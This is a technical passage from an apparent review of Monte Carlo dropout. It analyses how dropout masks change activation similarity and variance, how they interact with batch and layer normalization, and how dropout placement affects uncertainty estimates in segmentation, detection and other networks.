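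Counting units gives the same result. If 800 units all have the same activation and the drop rate is 0.5, each mask keeps about 400 of them, and any two masks share about 200. The cosine between the two masked activation vectors is therefore about 200/400, or 0.5.

Masks also multiply the cosine between embeddings of different inputs by $k$. Suppose two images have unmasked embeddings with a cosine of 0.8. At a drop rate of 0.5, their masked embeddings have a cosine of about 0.4, and two masked embeddings of the same image have a cosine of about 0.5. These are less alike than the unmasked embeddings of the two different images. A distance threshold chosen on unmasked embeddings would therefore be wrong for masked ones.

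The accuracy of these approximations depends on how many units are active. With $K$ equally active units, the relative standard deviation of the squared length across masks is $\sqrt{p/(kK)}$. At a drop rate of 0.5, that is 3.5% for 800 units but 32% for ten. A layer with 800 units behaves more like the ten-unit case if ten of them account for nearly all the activation.

Averaging many masked copies of an embedding $h$ gives a result close to $h$. The average of $T$ copies differs from $h$ by about $\sqrt{p/(kT)}$ times the length of $h$, where $p$ is the drop rate and $k = 1 - p$. For 30 passes at a drop rate of 0.5, the difference is 18%. This works only at the first masked layer. In later layers, the average can differ from the deterministic activation even with unlimited passes.

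### After the next layer

Dropout also preserves the mean of the next layer's weighted sum, but usually not the mean of its activations. Suppose a unit receives two activations of 1, with weights 1 and −1. In a deterministic pass, the sum is 0, so ReLU outputs 0. At a drop rate of 0.5, the sum is 2 a quarter of the time, −2 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, so the average activation is 0.5. A unit that outputs 0 in the deterministic pass can therefore be active in many stochastic passes.

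The distribution of the weighted sum depends on how many inputs contribute to it. If many independently masked inputs make contributions of similar size, their sum is close to normal. If one input contributes 10 and the rest contribute little, the sum at a drop rate of 0.5 has two peaks, near 0 and near 20. *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* (Sicking et al., 2020) proves that these sums become normal in untrained networks of unlimited width. In networks of finite width, however, Sicking and colleagues found correlated, non-normal sums, which they traced to strongly correlated weights. Non-normal sums are a problem for sampling-free methods that treat every sum as normal, because a mean and a variance can't describe a distribution with two peaks.

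The extra variance can also build up over many layers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, showed that, with random weights centred on zero, masks multiply the variance of a unit's input by $1/k$, where $k$ is the probability of keeping a unit. In a ReLU network without biases, He initialization, a common way to set starting weights, keeps the variance constant from layer to layer when dropout is off. With dropout on, the variance grows by a factor of $1/k$ at every layer. Over 20 layers, it grows by a factor of about 8 at a drop rate of 0.1 and about a million at 0.5.

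Hendrycks and Gimpel corrected the starting weights for this growth. They trained a deep image network on CIFAR-10 with drop rates of 0.3 to 0.5 in many of its layers. The correction lowered the test error from 24.65% to 7.41% with one training algorithm, but only from 10.54% to 9.51% with another, Adam. The benefit evidently depends a lot on how well the training algorithm handles badly scaled activations.

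### Batch normalization

Batch normalization prevents this growth by rescaling activations, but in evaluation mode it relies on running averages from training. In *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) pointed out that these averages describe masked activations, while a deterministic pass produces unmasked ones, a difference they call variance shift.

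If a normalization layer comes directly after dropout, its stored variance is $(c^2+v)/k - c^2$, but the actual variance in a deterministic pass is $v$. With $c = v = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the stored variance is 3 and the actual variance is 1. The layer therefore divides by $\sqrt 3$ instead of 1, and its output has a standard deviation of 0.58. Later layers receive activations on a scale that did not occur in training, and each further normalization layer can add more error.

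The mismatch is smaller when a layer of weights lies between dropout and normalization. Li and colleagues assumed that all the inputs to a unit have the same mean, variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$. The ratio of the actual variance to the stored one is then

$$\frac{v + E}{(c^2+v)/k - c^2 + E}, \qquad E = v\,\rho\left(\frac{(\sum_j w_j)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} - 1\right)$$

The term $E$ comes from inputs that rise and fall together. Their shared variation adds up across the sum, while the noise from independent masks partly averages out, so a large $E$ brings the ratio closer to 1. The fraction in brackets tends to be larger in wider layers. Li and colleagues measured its average in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found 2.9 for the fairly narrow PreResNet and 52.7 for Wide ResNet. With $c = v = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.1, the ratio would be 0.37 for PreResNet and 0.76 for Wide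 ResNet. This difference could explain why dropout had helped Wide ResNets but harmed most other networks with batch normalization.

The mismatch also appeared on training images. When Li and colleagues switched networks from training mode to evaluation mode, the networks misclassified many training images they had previously classified correctly. Overfitting can't explain this, since the images and weights were the same in both modes.

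One can repair the network by running the training data through it with dropout off and updating only the stored statistics. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this for the variances of DenseNets, a type of deep image network. The error fell from 23.91% to 22.48% on CIFAR-100 at a drop rate of 0.3, and from 5.62% to 5.38% on CIFAR-10 at a drop rate of 0.2.

Li and colleagues also re-estimated the means, in networks with a drop rate of 0.5 directly before normalization layers. This reduced their DenseNet's error on CIFAR-10 from 8.70% to 6.82%, but the same network trained without dropout had an error of 4.72%. Re-estimation therefore removed only about half of the added error, so variance shift can't fully explain it. A drop rate of 0.5 throughout such a small network may have made it harder to train.

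Monte Carlo dropout avoids the mismatch because it keeps dropout active at the training rate. The first normalization layer receives activations with the same distribution as in training, so its stored variance is correct. Its output then has the right distribution too, as does the output of every later layer by the same reasoning. This assumes that the inputs resemble the training data and that the weights had nearly stopped changing when the running averages were collected. It also requires batch normalization to be in evaluation mode. The stored averages are wrong for masked activations if the network was trained without dropout or with a different dropout rate.

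In a network with variance shift, Monte Carlo dropout may be more accurate than a deterministic pass partly because the deterministic pass uses the wrong statistics, so a fair comparison would correct them first. But the corrected statistics are wrong for stochastic passes. In the example, the stored variance would be 1 after correction, while the masked activations would still have a variance of 3. Using both kinds of pass therefore requires two sets of statistics.

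Li and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift. With a single dropout layer placed after the last normalization layer, the error of a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 22.58% to 21.86% at a drop rate of 0.1 but rose to 23.49% at a rate of 0.5. Another version multiplies each activation by a random number close to 1 instead of dropping units. This adds less noise, so it causes less variance shift but would also produce less disagreement between passes.

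### Layer normalization in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, normally use layer normalization or a simpler variant called RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides each vector of activations by its own root mean square. It stores no averages from training, so the kind of variance shift that Li and colleagues describe can't occur, although dropout causes a different mismatch.

A transformer block computes an update $u$ and adds it to a running vector $r$, which gives $x = r + u$. The next block normalizes $x$ before applying its weights. Dropout usually acts on $u$, before the addition. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, showed that this placement weakens the mean signal during training. The masks leave the mean of $x$ unchanged but increase its mean square, so normalization divides by a larger number. For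 a very wide layer with independent, identically distributed activations, the mean input to the next layer's units shrinks by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{p}{k}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{mean square of } u}{\text{mean square of } x}$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.97 at a drop rate of 0.1 and 0.91 at 0.3. If the mask covers the whole vector, $\kappa$ is 1 and the factor is $\sqrt k$. In that case, normalization cancels both the growth in length and the division by $k$ that was meant to preserve the mean. A deterministic pass has no masks and no shrinkage, so the next layer receives a larger mean input than it did in training.

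Vasylenko and colleagues suggest applying dropout after normalization, directly before the weights. This keeps the mean the same in training and in a deterministic pass, but masks still add variance. They therefore also propose variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), which scales and shifts the masked vector to restore the mean and variance of each activation. In SmolLM3, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, ordinary dropout after normalization changed the variance of the next layer's inputs by 29% on average in the first 18 layers and by 37% in the last 18. With VPAD, the changes were 9% and 6%.

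They tested the placements by training SmolLM3 further on texts of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then asking it to find a sentence hidden in a longer text. At a drop rate of 0.3, the model with dropout before normalization scored 82.2% at 8,000 tokens and 6.2% at 16,000. With dropout after normalization, it scored 100% at every length up to 256,000 tokens. Without dropout, it scored zero at 8,000 tokens.

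The difference is large, but the mismatch in the mean may not be its only cause. Dropout before normalization masks only the block's update, while dropout after normalization masks the whole vector, which is a stronger intervention at the same drop rate. These tests also used deterministic passes, so they don't measure uncertainty. Stochastic passes at the training rate would have the same shrinkage as training, so the mean would not be mismatched, for the same reason that these passes avoid variance shift.

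### Two passes through a deep network

A single mask makes two copies of an embedding less alike, and further masks can push them further apart. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, calculated how quickly this happens in very wide networks with random starting weights. Write $s_l$ for the cosine between two signals after $l$ masked layers. For a ReLU network without biases, the next layer gives

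$$s_{l+1} = \frac{k}{\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-s_l^2} + (\pi - \arccos s_l)\,s_l\right]$$

Two passes of the same input start with $s_0 = 1$. The square root is then zero and the arccosine is zero, which leaves $s_1 = k$, in agreement with the calculation for a single layer. The same formula applies to two different inputs. Repeating it for the same input and for two inputs with an initial cosine of zero gives these values:

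| Masked layers | Same input, drop rate 0.1 | Different inputs, drop rate 0.1 | Same input, drop rate 0.5 | Different inputs, drop rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With each layer, activations from two passes of the same input become less similar, while those from different inputs become more similar, because random ReLU layers make all their outputs somewhat similar. Both cosine similarities approach the same limit. At a drop rate of 0.5, two passes of one input are hardly more alike after four layers than passes of two unrelated inputs. At 0.1, the difference is still clear after four layers.

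Lowering the drop rate $p$ lets information about the input reach deeper layers, but the depth grows slowly. For ReLU and small $p$, the number of layers over which differences between inputs fade is proportional to $p^{-1/3}$, so cutting the drop rate to an eighth doubles this depth. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, this depth is proportional to $p^{-1/2}$ when the initial weights have a critical scale, so the same cut multiplies it by about 2.8.

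At the critical scale, a small difference between two signals keeps its size from one layer to the next when dropout is off. With smaller weights the difference shrinks, and with larger weights it grows. For smooth activation functions near the critical scale, the limit $s^*$ for two passes is approximately

$$1 - s^* \approx \frac{t + \sqrt{t^2 + 2gh}}{g}$$

Here $h is how much the masks in one layer lower the cosine between signals that start out identical, and $g$ depends on the curvature of the activation function. $t$ is zero at the critical scale, negative for smaller weights and positive for larger ones. With $g = 1$ and $h = 0.01$, the passes settle at a cosine of about 0.96 for $t = -0.2$, 0.86 for $t = 0$ and 0.73 for $t = 0.1$. The same masks can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether the layers shrink or amplify small differences.

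Random biases reduce the drift because they are the same on both passes. In Fernandez Sarmiento's model, $h$ equals the drop rate times the share of each unit's input variance that doesn't come from the biases.

Training can change these results considerably. The loss penalises variation between passes on the training data, so trained networks probably keep passes of the same familiar input closer together than in the table. Fernandez Sarmiento measured the cosines between different CIFAR-10 images in a ReLU network with 12 hidden layers of 256 units, with dropout active. With random weights, the cosines matched the calculation well. But at a drop rate of 0.001, 35 epochs of training lowered the average cosine in the last hidden layer from 0.90 to 0.76, although the calculation gives an eventual limit of 0.98. The experiment did not compare two passes of the same image, so it doesn't show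 how much training reduces the drift between them.

### What training with dropout does to the features

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to reduce co-adaptation. At a drop rate of 0.5, a feature that needs four units working together survives on only one pass in 16. If each of the four can carry the feature alone, it survives on 15 passes in 16. Training with masks should therefore reduce co-adaptation by favouring small groups of units with several copies of the same information.

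Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, found this pattern in an intermediate layer of MNIST networks. Their method records only whether each unit is on or off, then searches for groups of units whose joint state is strongly related to the output, leaving out units that merely repeat information from the others. As they raised the drop rate in training, the groups became smaller and more units were redundant. The result fits the explanation well, but it comes from a small digit classifier, and reducing activations to on or off can discard information.

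Redundancy also reduces the spread between passes, because a contribution shared among many units varies less when masks drop some of them. The training loss penalises this variation, which encourages redundancy. A small spread on familiar inputs may therefore mean that the network has learned enough copies of a feature to preserve it when some are dropped, even if the data did not determine that feature precisely.

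*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) analyzes co-adaptation mathematically in a simple two-layer network. A fixed network assigns noisy labels to random inputs, and a second network learns to reproduce those labels. In the main example, the fixed network has one hidden unit and the learning network has two. Each learning unit's weights are a mixture of the fixed unit's weights and an error caused by the noise. Averaging the two units halves the error variance if their errors are independent and have the same variance, but doesn't help if the errors are identical.

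Without dropout, both units train on every example and develop similar errors. At a drop rate of 0.32, they often train separately, and their errors are less correlated. Each unit is also less accurate because it receives fewer updates, but the network as a whole is more accurate in this example.

The best drop rate in this model rises with the label noise. For the same two-unit network at a learning rate of 1, Mori and Mignacco's formula for the early stage of training gives a best drop rate of 0.09 with no label noise, 0.23 with noise of standard deviation 0.3, and 0.66 with noise of standard deviation 1. Too much dropout can stop units from learning different features. When the learning and fixed networks have the same number of hidden units and the learning rate is small, every learning unit stays equally similar to all the fixed network's units if the drop rate is above a threshold.

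### Activations under label noise

In *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, Goel and Chen (2021) examined activations in networks trained on data with some wrong labels. They gave 35% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, and also used Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with natural labelling mistakes. On each dataset, they trained one network without dropout and one with dropout in every layer. The dropout networks were more accurate on correctly labelled test images.

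For each unit, or each channel in a convolutional layer, Goel and Chen measured the mean activation over the test images and its standard deviation from image to image, which they call volatility. They also counted units whose mean activation stayed below a small threshold as unresponsive. These are the averages for the hidden layers of the MNIST networks, with the value without dropout first:

| Layer | Mean activation | Volatility | Unresponsive units |
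|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 1.009 / 0.244 | 0.215 / 0.065 | 0% / 17% |
| Second convolutional | 1.394 / 0.204 | 0.537 / 0.109 | 0% / 25% |
| First fully connected | 1.438 / 0.157 | 2.386 / 0.421 | 9% / 51% |
| Second fully connected | 0.838 / 0.121 | 1.335 / 0.214 | 0% / 20% |

Most layers on the other two datasets showed the same pattern, with a few exceptions. Dropout lowered the share of unresponsive units from 20% to 8% in the second fully connected layer of the CIFAR-10 network, and from 64% to 47% in the last convolutional layer of the Animal-10N network.

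Goel and Chen conclude that dropout makes representations less volatile and more sparse, and that this protects the network from wrong labels. The lower volatility may only reflect smaller activations. In the first fully connected layer of the MNIST network, dropout raises the ratio of volatility to mean activation from 1.7 to 2.7. This ratio rises in 15 of the 16 hidden layers across the three datasets, so relative to their mean, activations usually vary more between images in the dropout networks. Smaller activations also put more units below a fixed threshold, which could explain part of the apparent sparsity.

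The reason for the higher accuracy is also uncertain. Goel and Chen compared activations but included no networks trained on correct labels, so they can't distinguish a response to label noise from a general effect of dropout. Mori and Mignacco's calculation suggests another possible reason, since less correlated errors would help even if the activations were no sparser.

### Masked copies as training pairs

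SimCSE, a method that Gao, Yao and Chen introduced in 2021, runs the same sentence through a language model twice with different dropout masks, which gives two slightly different embeddings. Training then brings these two embeddings closer together and pushes the embeddings of different sentences apart.

In the random networks that Fernandez Sarmiento analysed, two passes of one input gradually become no more alike than passes of different inputs. SimCSE instead trains the model to make two passes of one sentence more alike than passes of different sentences. The embeddings of a familiar sentence would probably vary less between passes in such a model, but partly because of the training objective, so low variation would be weak evidence that the model is certain about the sentence's meaning.

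## Which layers receive dropout

The spread between passes depends on which layers receive dropout as well as on the drop rate. In *RBUE*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that people often choose these layers by trial and error or fix them in advance, and that this may give poor results.

### How much spread one layer adds

Take a network with dropout at a single layer whose activations are $h_j$, and let $f$ be one of the network's outputs. A mask changes $h_j$ by $\delta_j = h_j(r_j/k - 1)$, which is zero on average and has a variance of $h_j^2\,p/k$. If these changes are small, the output moves by roughly each change times the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

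$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\,\delta_j$$

The mask values are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

$$\text{output variance} \approx \frac{p}{k}\sum_j \Big(h_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\Big)^2$$

The product in brackets is the unit's contribution, so a unit adds to the spread only if it is active and the output is sensitive to it. The formula is exact when everything after the mask is linear, because the slopes are then constant.

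When non-linear layers follow the mask, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose a ReLU unit receives two masked activations of 1, with weights 1 and −1.1. In a deterministic pass the sum is −0.1, so the unit outputs 0, and small changes in the activations don't affect it. The formula therefore gives a variance of zero. But at a drop rate of 0.5, a quarter of the masks keep only the first activation and double it. The unit outputs 2 on those passes and 0 on the others, so the actual variance is 0.75.

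Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, applied the same kind of expansion to the training loss. When several layers have dropout, the cross terms between them cancel because the layers' masks are independent, so each layer adds its own sum. The same is true of the output variance, to this order of approximation.

Wei and colleagues also found that dropout training penalises these same activations and slopes. The penalty weights a class with probability $\pi$ by $\pi(1-\pi)$, so it is strongest for classes that are plausible but not certain. Training with masks at a layer therefore reduces that layer's contributions on the training inputs. If someone switches on masks at a layer only at prediction time, its contributions have not been reduced in this way and may be much larger.

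### Masks before the last layer

In the simplest placement, the only masks act on the embedding just before the final weighted sum. The slope for each unit is then its weight $w_j$, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for a masked weighted sum. Suppose the embedding is $(2, 1, 0)$, the weights are $(1, -1, 3)$ and the drop rate is 0.5, so that $p/k = 1$:

$$\text{variance} = (2\cdot 1)^2 + (1\cdot(-1))^2 + (0\cdot 3)^2 = 5$$

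Listing the masks gives the same answer. The four combinations for the two active units produce outputs of −2, 0, 2 and 4, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. The unit with the largest weight adds nothing because it is inactive.

Halving the embedding to $(1, 0.5, 0)$ lowers the variance to 1.25. The weights and the drop rate are the same for every input, so the spread depends on the input only through its embedding. If an unfamiliar image activates the learned features weakly, its embedding is small and its spread can be lower than a familiar image's.

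In a classifier, the softmax can make the probabilities vary more between passes even when the scores vary less. Suppose the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between passes. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the probability of "cat" ranges from 0.982 to 0.9997. If the embedding halves and the output layer has no bias terms, the average lead falls to 3 and its standard deviation to 1, so the probability ranges from 0.88 to 0.98. A deterministic pass would also show this change, since its confidence would fall from 0.998 to 0.953, so the dropout masks add little information here.

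The last-layer formula also explains why the spread tends to grow with the size of the output. If the last layer has no constant term, the $K$ contributions $w_jh_j$ add up to the output $f$, so the sum of their squares is at least $f^2/K$. The standard deviation between passes is therefore at least $|f|\sqrt{p/(kK)}$, however familiar the input is.

Verdoja and Kyrki suggest that non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this link, and that networks with widely varying outputs might do better with dropout only in their inner layers. But non-linearity alone isn't enough to weaken the link. In a ReLU network with no constants added after the mask, doubling the masked layer's activations doubles the output, so the contributions still add up to the output and the first-order formula gives the same minimum. Added constants, or activation functions that level off, could break the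 link.

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, tested last-layer dropout without retraining, on networks that predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA. They compared 100 passes with every dropout layer active to 100 passes with only the last one active. The last dropout layer alone produced a tiny spread in the predictions, and many inputs had no spread at all, so a detector that relies on the spread couldn't rank those inputs against each other. The spread can be zero if no active unit affects the output, or if the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that rounding hides the differences.

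The trained weights were the same in both conditions, so differences in training can't explain the result. But switching off dropout layers removes their terms from the variance, so we would expect a smaller spread. The test shows that the last layer contributed little to the spread in these networks, but it doesn't show how well last-layer dropout would work in a network trained with dropout only in that layer.

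### Moving the masks towards the input

Many networks consist of a large feature extractor, which turns the input into an embedding, and a small prediction head, which turns the embedding into an answer. Masks directly after the extractor change the embedding that the head receives, while masks throughout the head also change its hidden layers. Both options take little computation because the extractor has to run only once per input.

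With either option, two inputs with the same extractor output must have the same spread, but masks on earlier layers can give them different spreads. Suppose a value in the embedding is the difference between two earlier activations, which are 3 and 1 for one image and 10 and 8 for another. The value is 2 for both images, so masks on the embedding affect it equally. At a drop rate of 0.5, masks on the earlier activations give it a variance of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ for the first image and $10^2 + 8^2 = 164$ for the second. The spread from early masks can therefore reflect information that the embedding has lost. However, it depends on the size of the activations, which need not reflect how unfamiliar the image is.

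In a second task, identifying cell types from gene activity, Saran and colleagues kept the extractor fixed. They computed a 20-number embedding of each cell once and used dropout only in a small classifier, with 10 units per layer and a drop rate of 0.3. Monte Carlo dropout gave high uncertainty for every cell, possibly because the layers were so narrow. If all 10 units contribute equally, the standard deviation from one masked layer is $\sqrt{0.3/(0.7\times 10)}$, or 21% of the output. In a layer of 800 units at the same drop rate, it would be 2.3%. The spread also couldn't include any uncertainty about the embedding.

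Masks in early layers change nearly every feature the network computes. Each sample requires almost a full pass through the network, and the effects tend to be larger than those of masks in later layers. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) reports that dropping up to 30 neurons in a language model built to answer questions about eyes changed about 91% of its answers at layer 7, 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22.

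Placing dropout where it raises uncertainty most does not necessarily make errors easier to detect. In a network that labels every pixel of an image, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* compared masks after each block of the encoder, which compresses the image, with masks after each block of the decoder, which expands the result back to full size. The encoder masks gave higher uncertainty, but their AUROC for detecting errors was 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the decoder masks and 0.77 for a single dropout layer after the decoder. According to the paper, noise from the encoder spreads through the whole decoder and so doesn't concentrate where errors are likely. The difference in AUROC between the single layer and the decoder masks is too small to matter, but the single layer was also faster.

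Masks on the input remove parts of the data. They can show how much a prediction depends on a few pixels or measurements, but the result depends on how the data is encoded. If black is encoded as zero, masking a white digit on a black background deletes only parts of the digit, because the background pixels are already zero. With the colours reversed, masking deletes only parts of the background. Input masks also impose the minimum spread described earlier.

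Applying dropout to every layer lets every level of representation vary, and the Bayesian derivation assumes this placement. It also takes the most computation, and each extra dropout layer adds to the variance. Adding dropout layers without lowering the rate therefore increases the total noise as well as spreading it across more layers.

### Comparisons in segmentation

Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) made one of the early comparisons of dropout placements in *Bayesian SegNet*. They trained a small segmentation network on CamVid, a collection of street scenes. The network had four encoder units and four decoder units, each with one or more convolutional layers. They tried six placements, all with a drop rate of 0.5, and averaged 50 passes. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The row without dropout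 uses a deterministic pass.

| Dropout placement | Pixels correct | Test overlap | Training overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 46.4% | 92.7% |
| After every encoder unit | 81.6% | 54.0% | 86.3% |
| After every decoder unit | 82.6% | 46.1% | 92.4% |
| After every encoder and decoder unit | 79.8% | 54.0% | 80.6% |
| After the deepest half of both | 81.6% | 55.8% | 85.9% |
| Once, between encoder and decoder | 82.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% |
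| Once, before the classifier | 84.2% | 46.8% | 92.3% |

Kendall and colleagues concluded that dropout throughout the network restricted training too much, so they applied it only to the deepest half of the encoder and decoder. A single dropout layer in the middle of the network accounts for 6.8 of the 9.4 percentage points of improvement in overlap. Dropout before the classifier had almost no effect on overlap but gave the highest share of correct pixels, so the best placement depends on the measure.

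Their explanation is that early layers detect simple features such as edges and corners, which should be much the same in every plausible model and so don't need to vary. The table is only weak evidence for this. Adding masks to the outer layers lowered the overlap from 55.8% to 54.0%, but it also doubled the number of masked units, since the drop rate stayed the same. The extra noise could have lowered the overlap whichever layers it was added to.

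Batch normalization is a less likely cause. Kendall and colleagues computed its statistics with dropout off, which worked better in their tests. Those statistics describe unmasked activations, so they don't match the activations in passes with dropout on, and the mismatch should be worse with more dropout layers. But deterministic passes, which have no such mismatch, gave nearly the same overlaps, 54.2% for dropout everywhere and 55.7% for dropout in the deepest half.

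The comparison also provides little evidence about uncertainty, because Kendall and colleagues chose between the placements by segmentation performance and judged the uncertainty maps by eye. The maps looked similar across placements, with high values at object boundaries and on ambiguous objects.

The best drop rate can also change with the placement. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* (2025) used medical scans to compare ordinary dropout with a version that acts on the frequencies in a feature map. For liver tumours, higher rates worked better in the encoder and lower rates in the decoder. For the liver and most prostate tasks, ordinary dropout did better in the encoder or throughout the network, and frequency dropout did better in the decoder. The best placement in a test at one rate, with one kind of mask, may therefore not be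 the best under other settings.

### Classifying and locating objects in traffic

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, compared four placements of dropout on photographs of single objects from driving scenes. They trained one set of networks to classify the object into one of seven classes, such as car or pedestrian, and another to draw a box around it. Each network had one of three feature extractors and a head with two hidden layers of 128 units. Dropout went before the last layer, directly after the extractor, throughout the head, or everywhere. Each prediction used 20 passes. The tests included fog, rain, snow, a different camera, and corner cases such as concrete mixers and seated people.

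For classification, Diet and colleagues tuned the drop rate separately for each placement and network. They selected 0.05 for dropout everywhere in all three networks, but between 0.15 and 0.35 for the single layer after the extractor. The results therefore compare tuned combinations of placement and rate, which is useful to someone choosing a system but can't isolate the effect of placement. For localization, they selected 0.05 in every case, but the number of masked layers still differed.

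Diet and colleagues compared the placements under changed conditions with ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three networks. For classification, dropout after the extractor did best overall, though dropout before the last layer was more accurate on corner cases. Dropout throughout the head did markedly worse in rain. For localization, dropout before the last layer gave the best calibration, and dropout throughout the head gave the most accurate boxes. On ordinary images, dropout after the extractor worsened localization calibration in all three networks, and the researchers advise against it for localization.

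Applying dropout everywhere in ConvNeXt-Tiny raised classification accuracy on ordinary images from 94.8% to 95.4%, but lowered it from 72.9% to 69.7% in heavy rain and from 89.5% to 85.4% on corner cases. Calibration error improved slightly in heavy rain, from 0.032 to 0.028, and worsened on corner cases, from 0.057 to 0.067. There were only 438 corner-case images, so the fall in accuracy there amounts to about 18 images.

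Diet and colleagues infer that dropout should go in the layers that the expected change affects most. Rain would distort features, which favours dropout after the extractor. An unusual vehicle would affect the later representation of the object, which favours dropout before the last layer. This is plausible, but they didn't measure which layers each change affected, and they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. The rule would also be hard to use when nobody knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

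The study does not show which placement best detects unfamiliar classes. Its roughly 500 images of objects such as traffic cones and animals had bounding boxes but no valid class labels, so they appear only in the localization results. Diet and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark in which last-layer dropout was better calibrated than full dropout when images were artificially altered, but that benchmark did not test the detection of unfamiliar classes.

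A cleaner comparison would adjust the drop rate for each placement until all placements had equal accuracy, or equal average spread on familiar inputs, and then test the scores on unfamiliar inputs. Using the same drop rate for every placement isn't a substitute, because the relative noise also depends on the number of units in the layer. A rate of 0.012 in a layer of 10 equally contributing units produces as much relative noise as a rate of 0.5 in a layer of 800.

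### Units, channels and blocks

In convolutional networks, masks can remove groups of units instead of single ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and records each filter's responses in a grid, called a channel or feature map. Neighbouring responses are usually similar. With a 3 × 3 filter, two adjacent positions share six of their nine inputs. If a mask removes one response, the next layer can get much the same information from the responses around it.

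Many networks end by averaging each channel over all its positions, which makes this effect stronger. Suppose a channel has 7 × 7 positions with equal activations, and the drop rate is 0.1. The standard deviation of the average is 4.8% of its mean if units are dropped independently, and 33% if the whole channel is dropped together, as in channel dropout.

The variance formula extends to masks that cover groups. If each group $G$ of units shares one mask value and the groups don't overlap,

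$$\text{output variance} \approx \frac{p}{k}\sum_G \Big(\sum_{j\in G} h_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\Big)^2$$

When units in a group share a dropout mask, their contributions are added before squaring to get the variance. If nine neighbouring units each contribute 1 at a drop rate of 0.5, the variance is 9 with separate masks and 81 with a shared mask. Separate masks remove all nine units in one pass out of 512 on average, while a shared mask removes them in half of passes. Sharing a mask can also reduce the variance. Two units that contribute 1 and −1 give a variance of 2 with separate masks and zero with a shared one.

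*Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (2019) proposes masks at three scales: small patches of a feature map, whole channels, and whole layers. Removing related features together makes the passes differ more but can also make each pass less accurate. The paper describes this as a basic trade-off in Monte Carlo dropout.

DropBlock picks random centres and sets the square patch around each one to zero. The probability of picking a centre is much lower than the drop rate, because each centre removes many units. Away from the edges, a unit survives a 3 × 3 DropBlock only if none of the nine positions that could cover it is picked as a centre. A drop rate of 0.1 therefore requires a centre probability of about 0.012. Using 0.1 as the centre probability would remove about 61% of the units instead of 10%. *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty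 in Object Detection* (2021) keeps these masks active at prediction time.

### Dropping whole residual branches

Residual networks add the result of each block, $F_l$, to a copy of the block's input, which travels along a skip connection. Stochastic depth removes the whole result at once:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{r_l}{k}\,F_l(x_l)$$

When $r_l$ is zero, the block is dropped and its input passes through unchanged. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* continues to drop blocks at random during prediction. The method needs skip connections because without them a dropped block would pass nothing on.

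The skip connection limits the noise. If the input contributes 8 to an output and the branch contributes 2, dropping the branch at a rate of 0.2 gives the output a standard deviation of 1, or 10% of the total. Ordinary dropout inside a residual branch also leaves the information on the skip connection untouched.

Stochastic depth also has far fewer possible masks. Six branches allow only 64, and at a drop rate of 0.2, about 26% of passes keep all six. In a run of 20 passes, about five would give the same output. The paper's algorithm computes every branch and then multiplies it by its mask value, though a program could save time by skipping the dropped branches.

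### A comparison on object detectors

The stochastic depth paper compares its method with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout and DropBlock on three object detectors. The detectors were pretrained on COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, then trained further with the masks active. The table gives the best compromise between accuracy and uncertainty for each combination of method and detector. Detection accuracy is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The rejection score is the average precision of the remaining detections as detections are discarded, starting with the most uncertain, so higher is better.

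| Detector and method | Layers with masks | Drop rate | Detection accuracy | Calibration error | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, dropout | All | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN, DropBlock | All | 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN, stochastic depth | Layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x, dropout | Last 15 | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
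| YOLOv8x, DropBlock | Last | 0.05 | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv8x, stochastic depth | First 15 | 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
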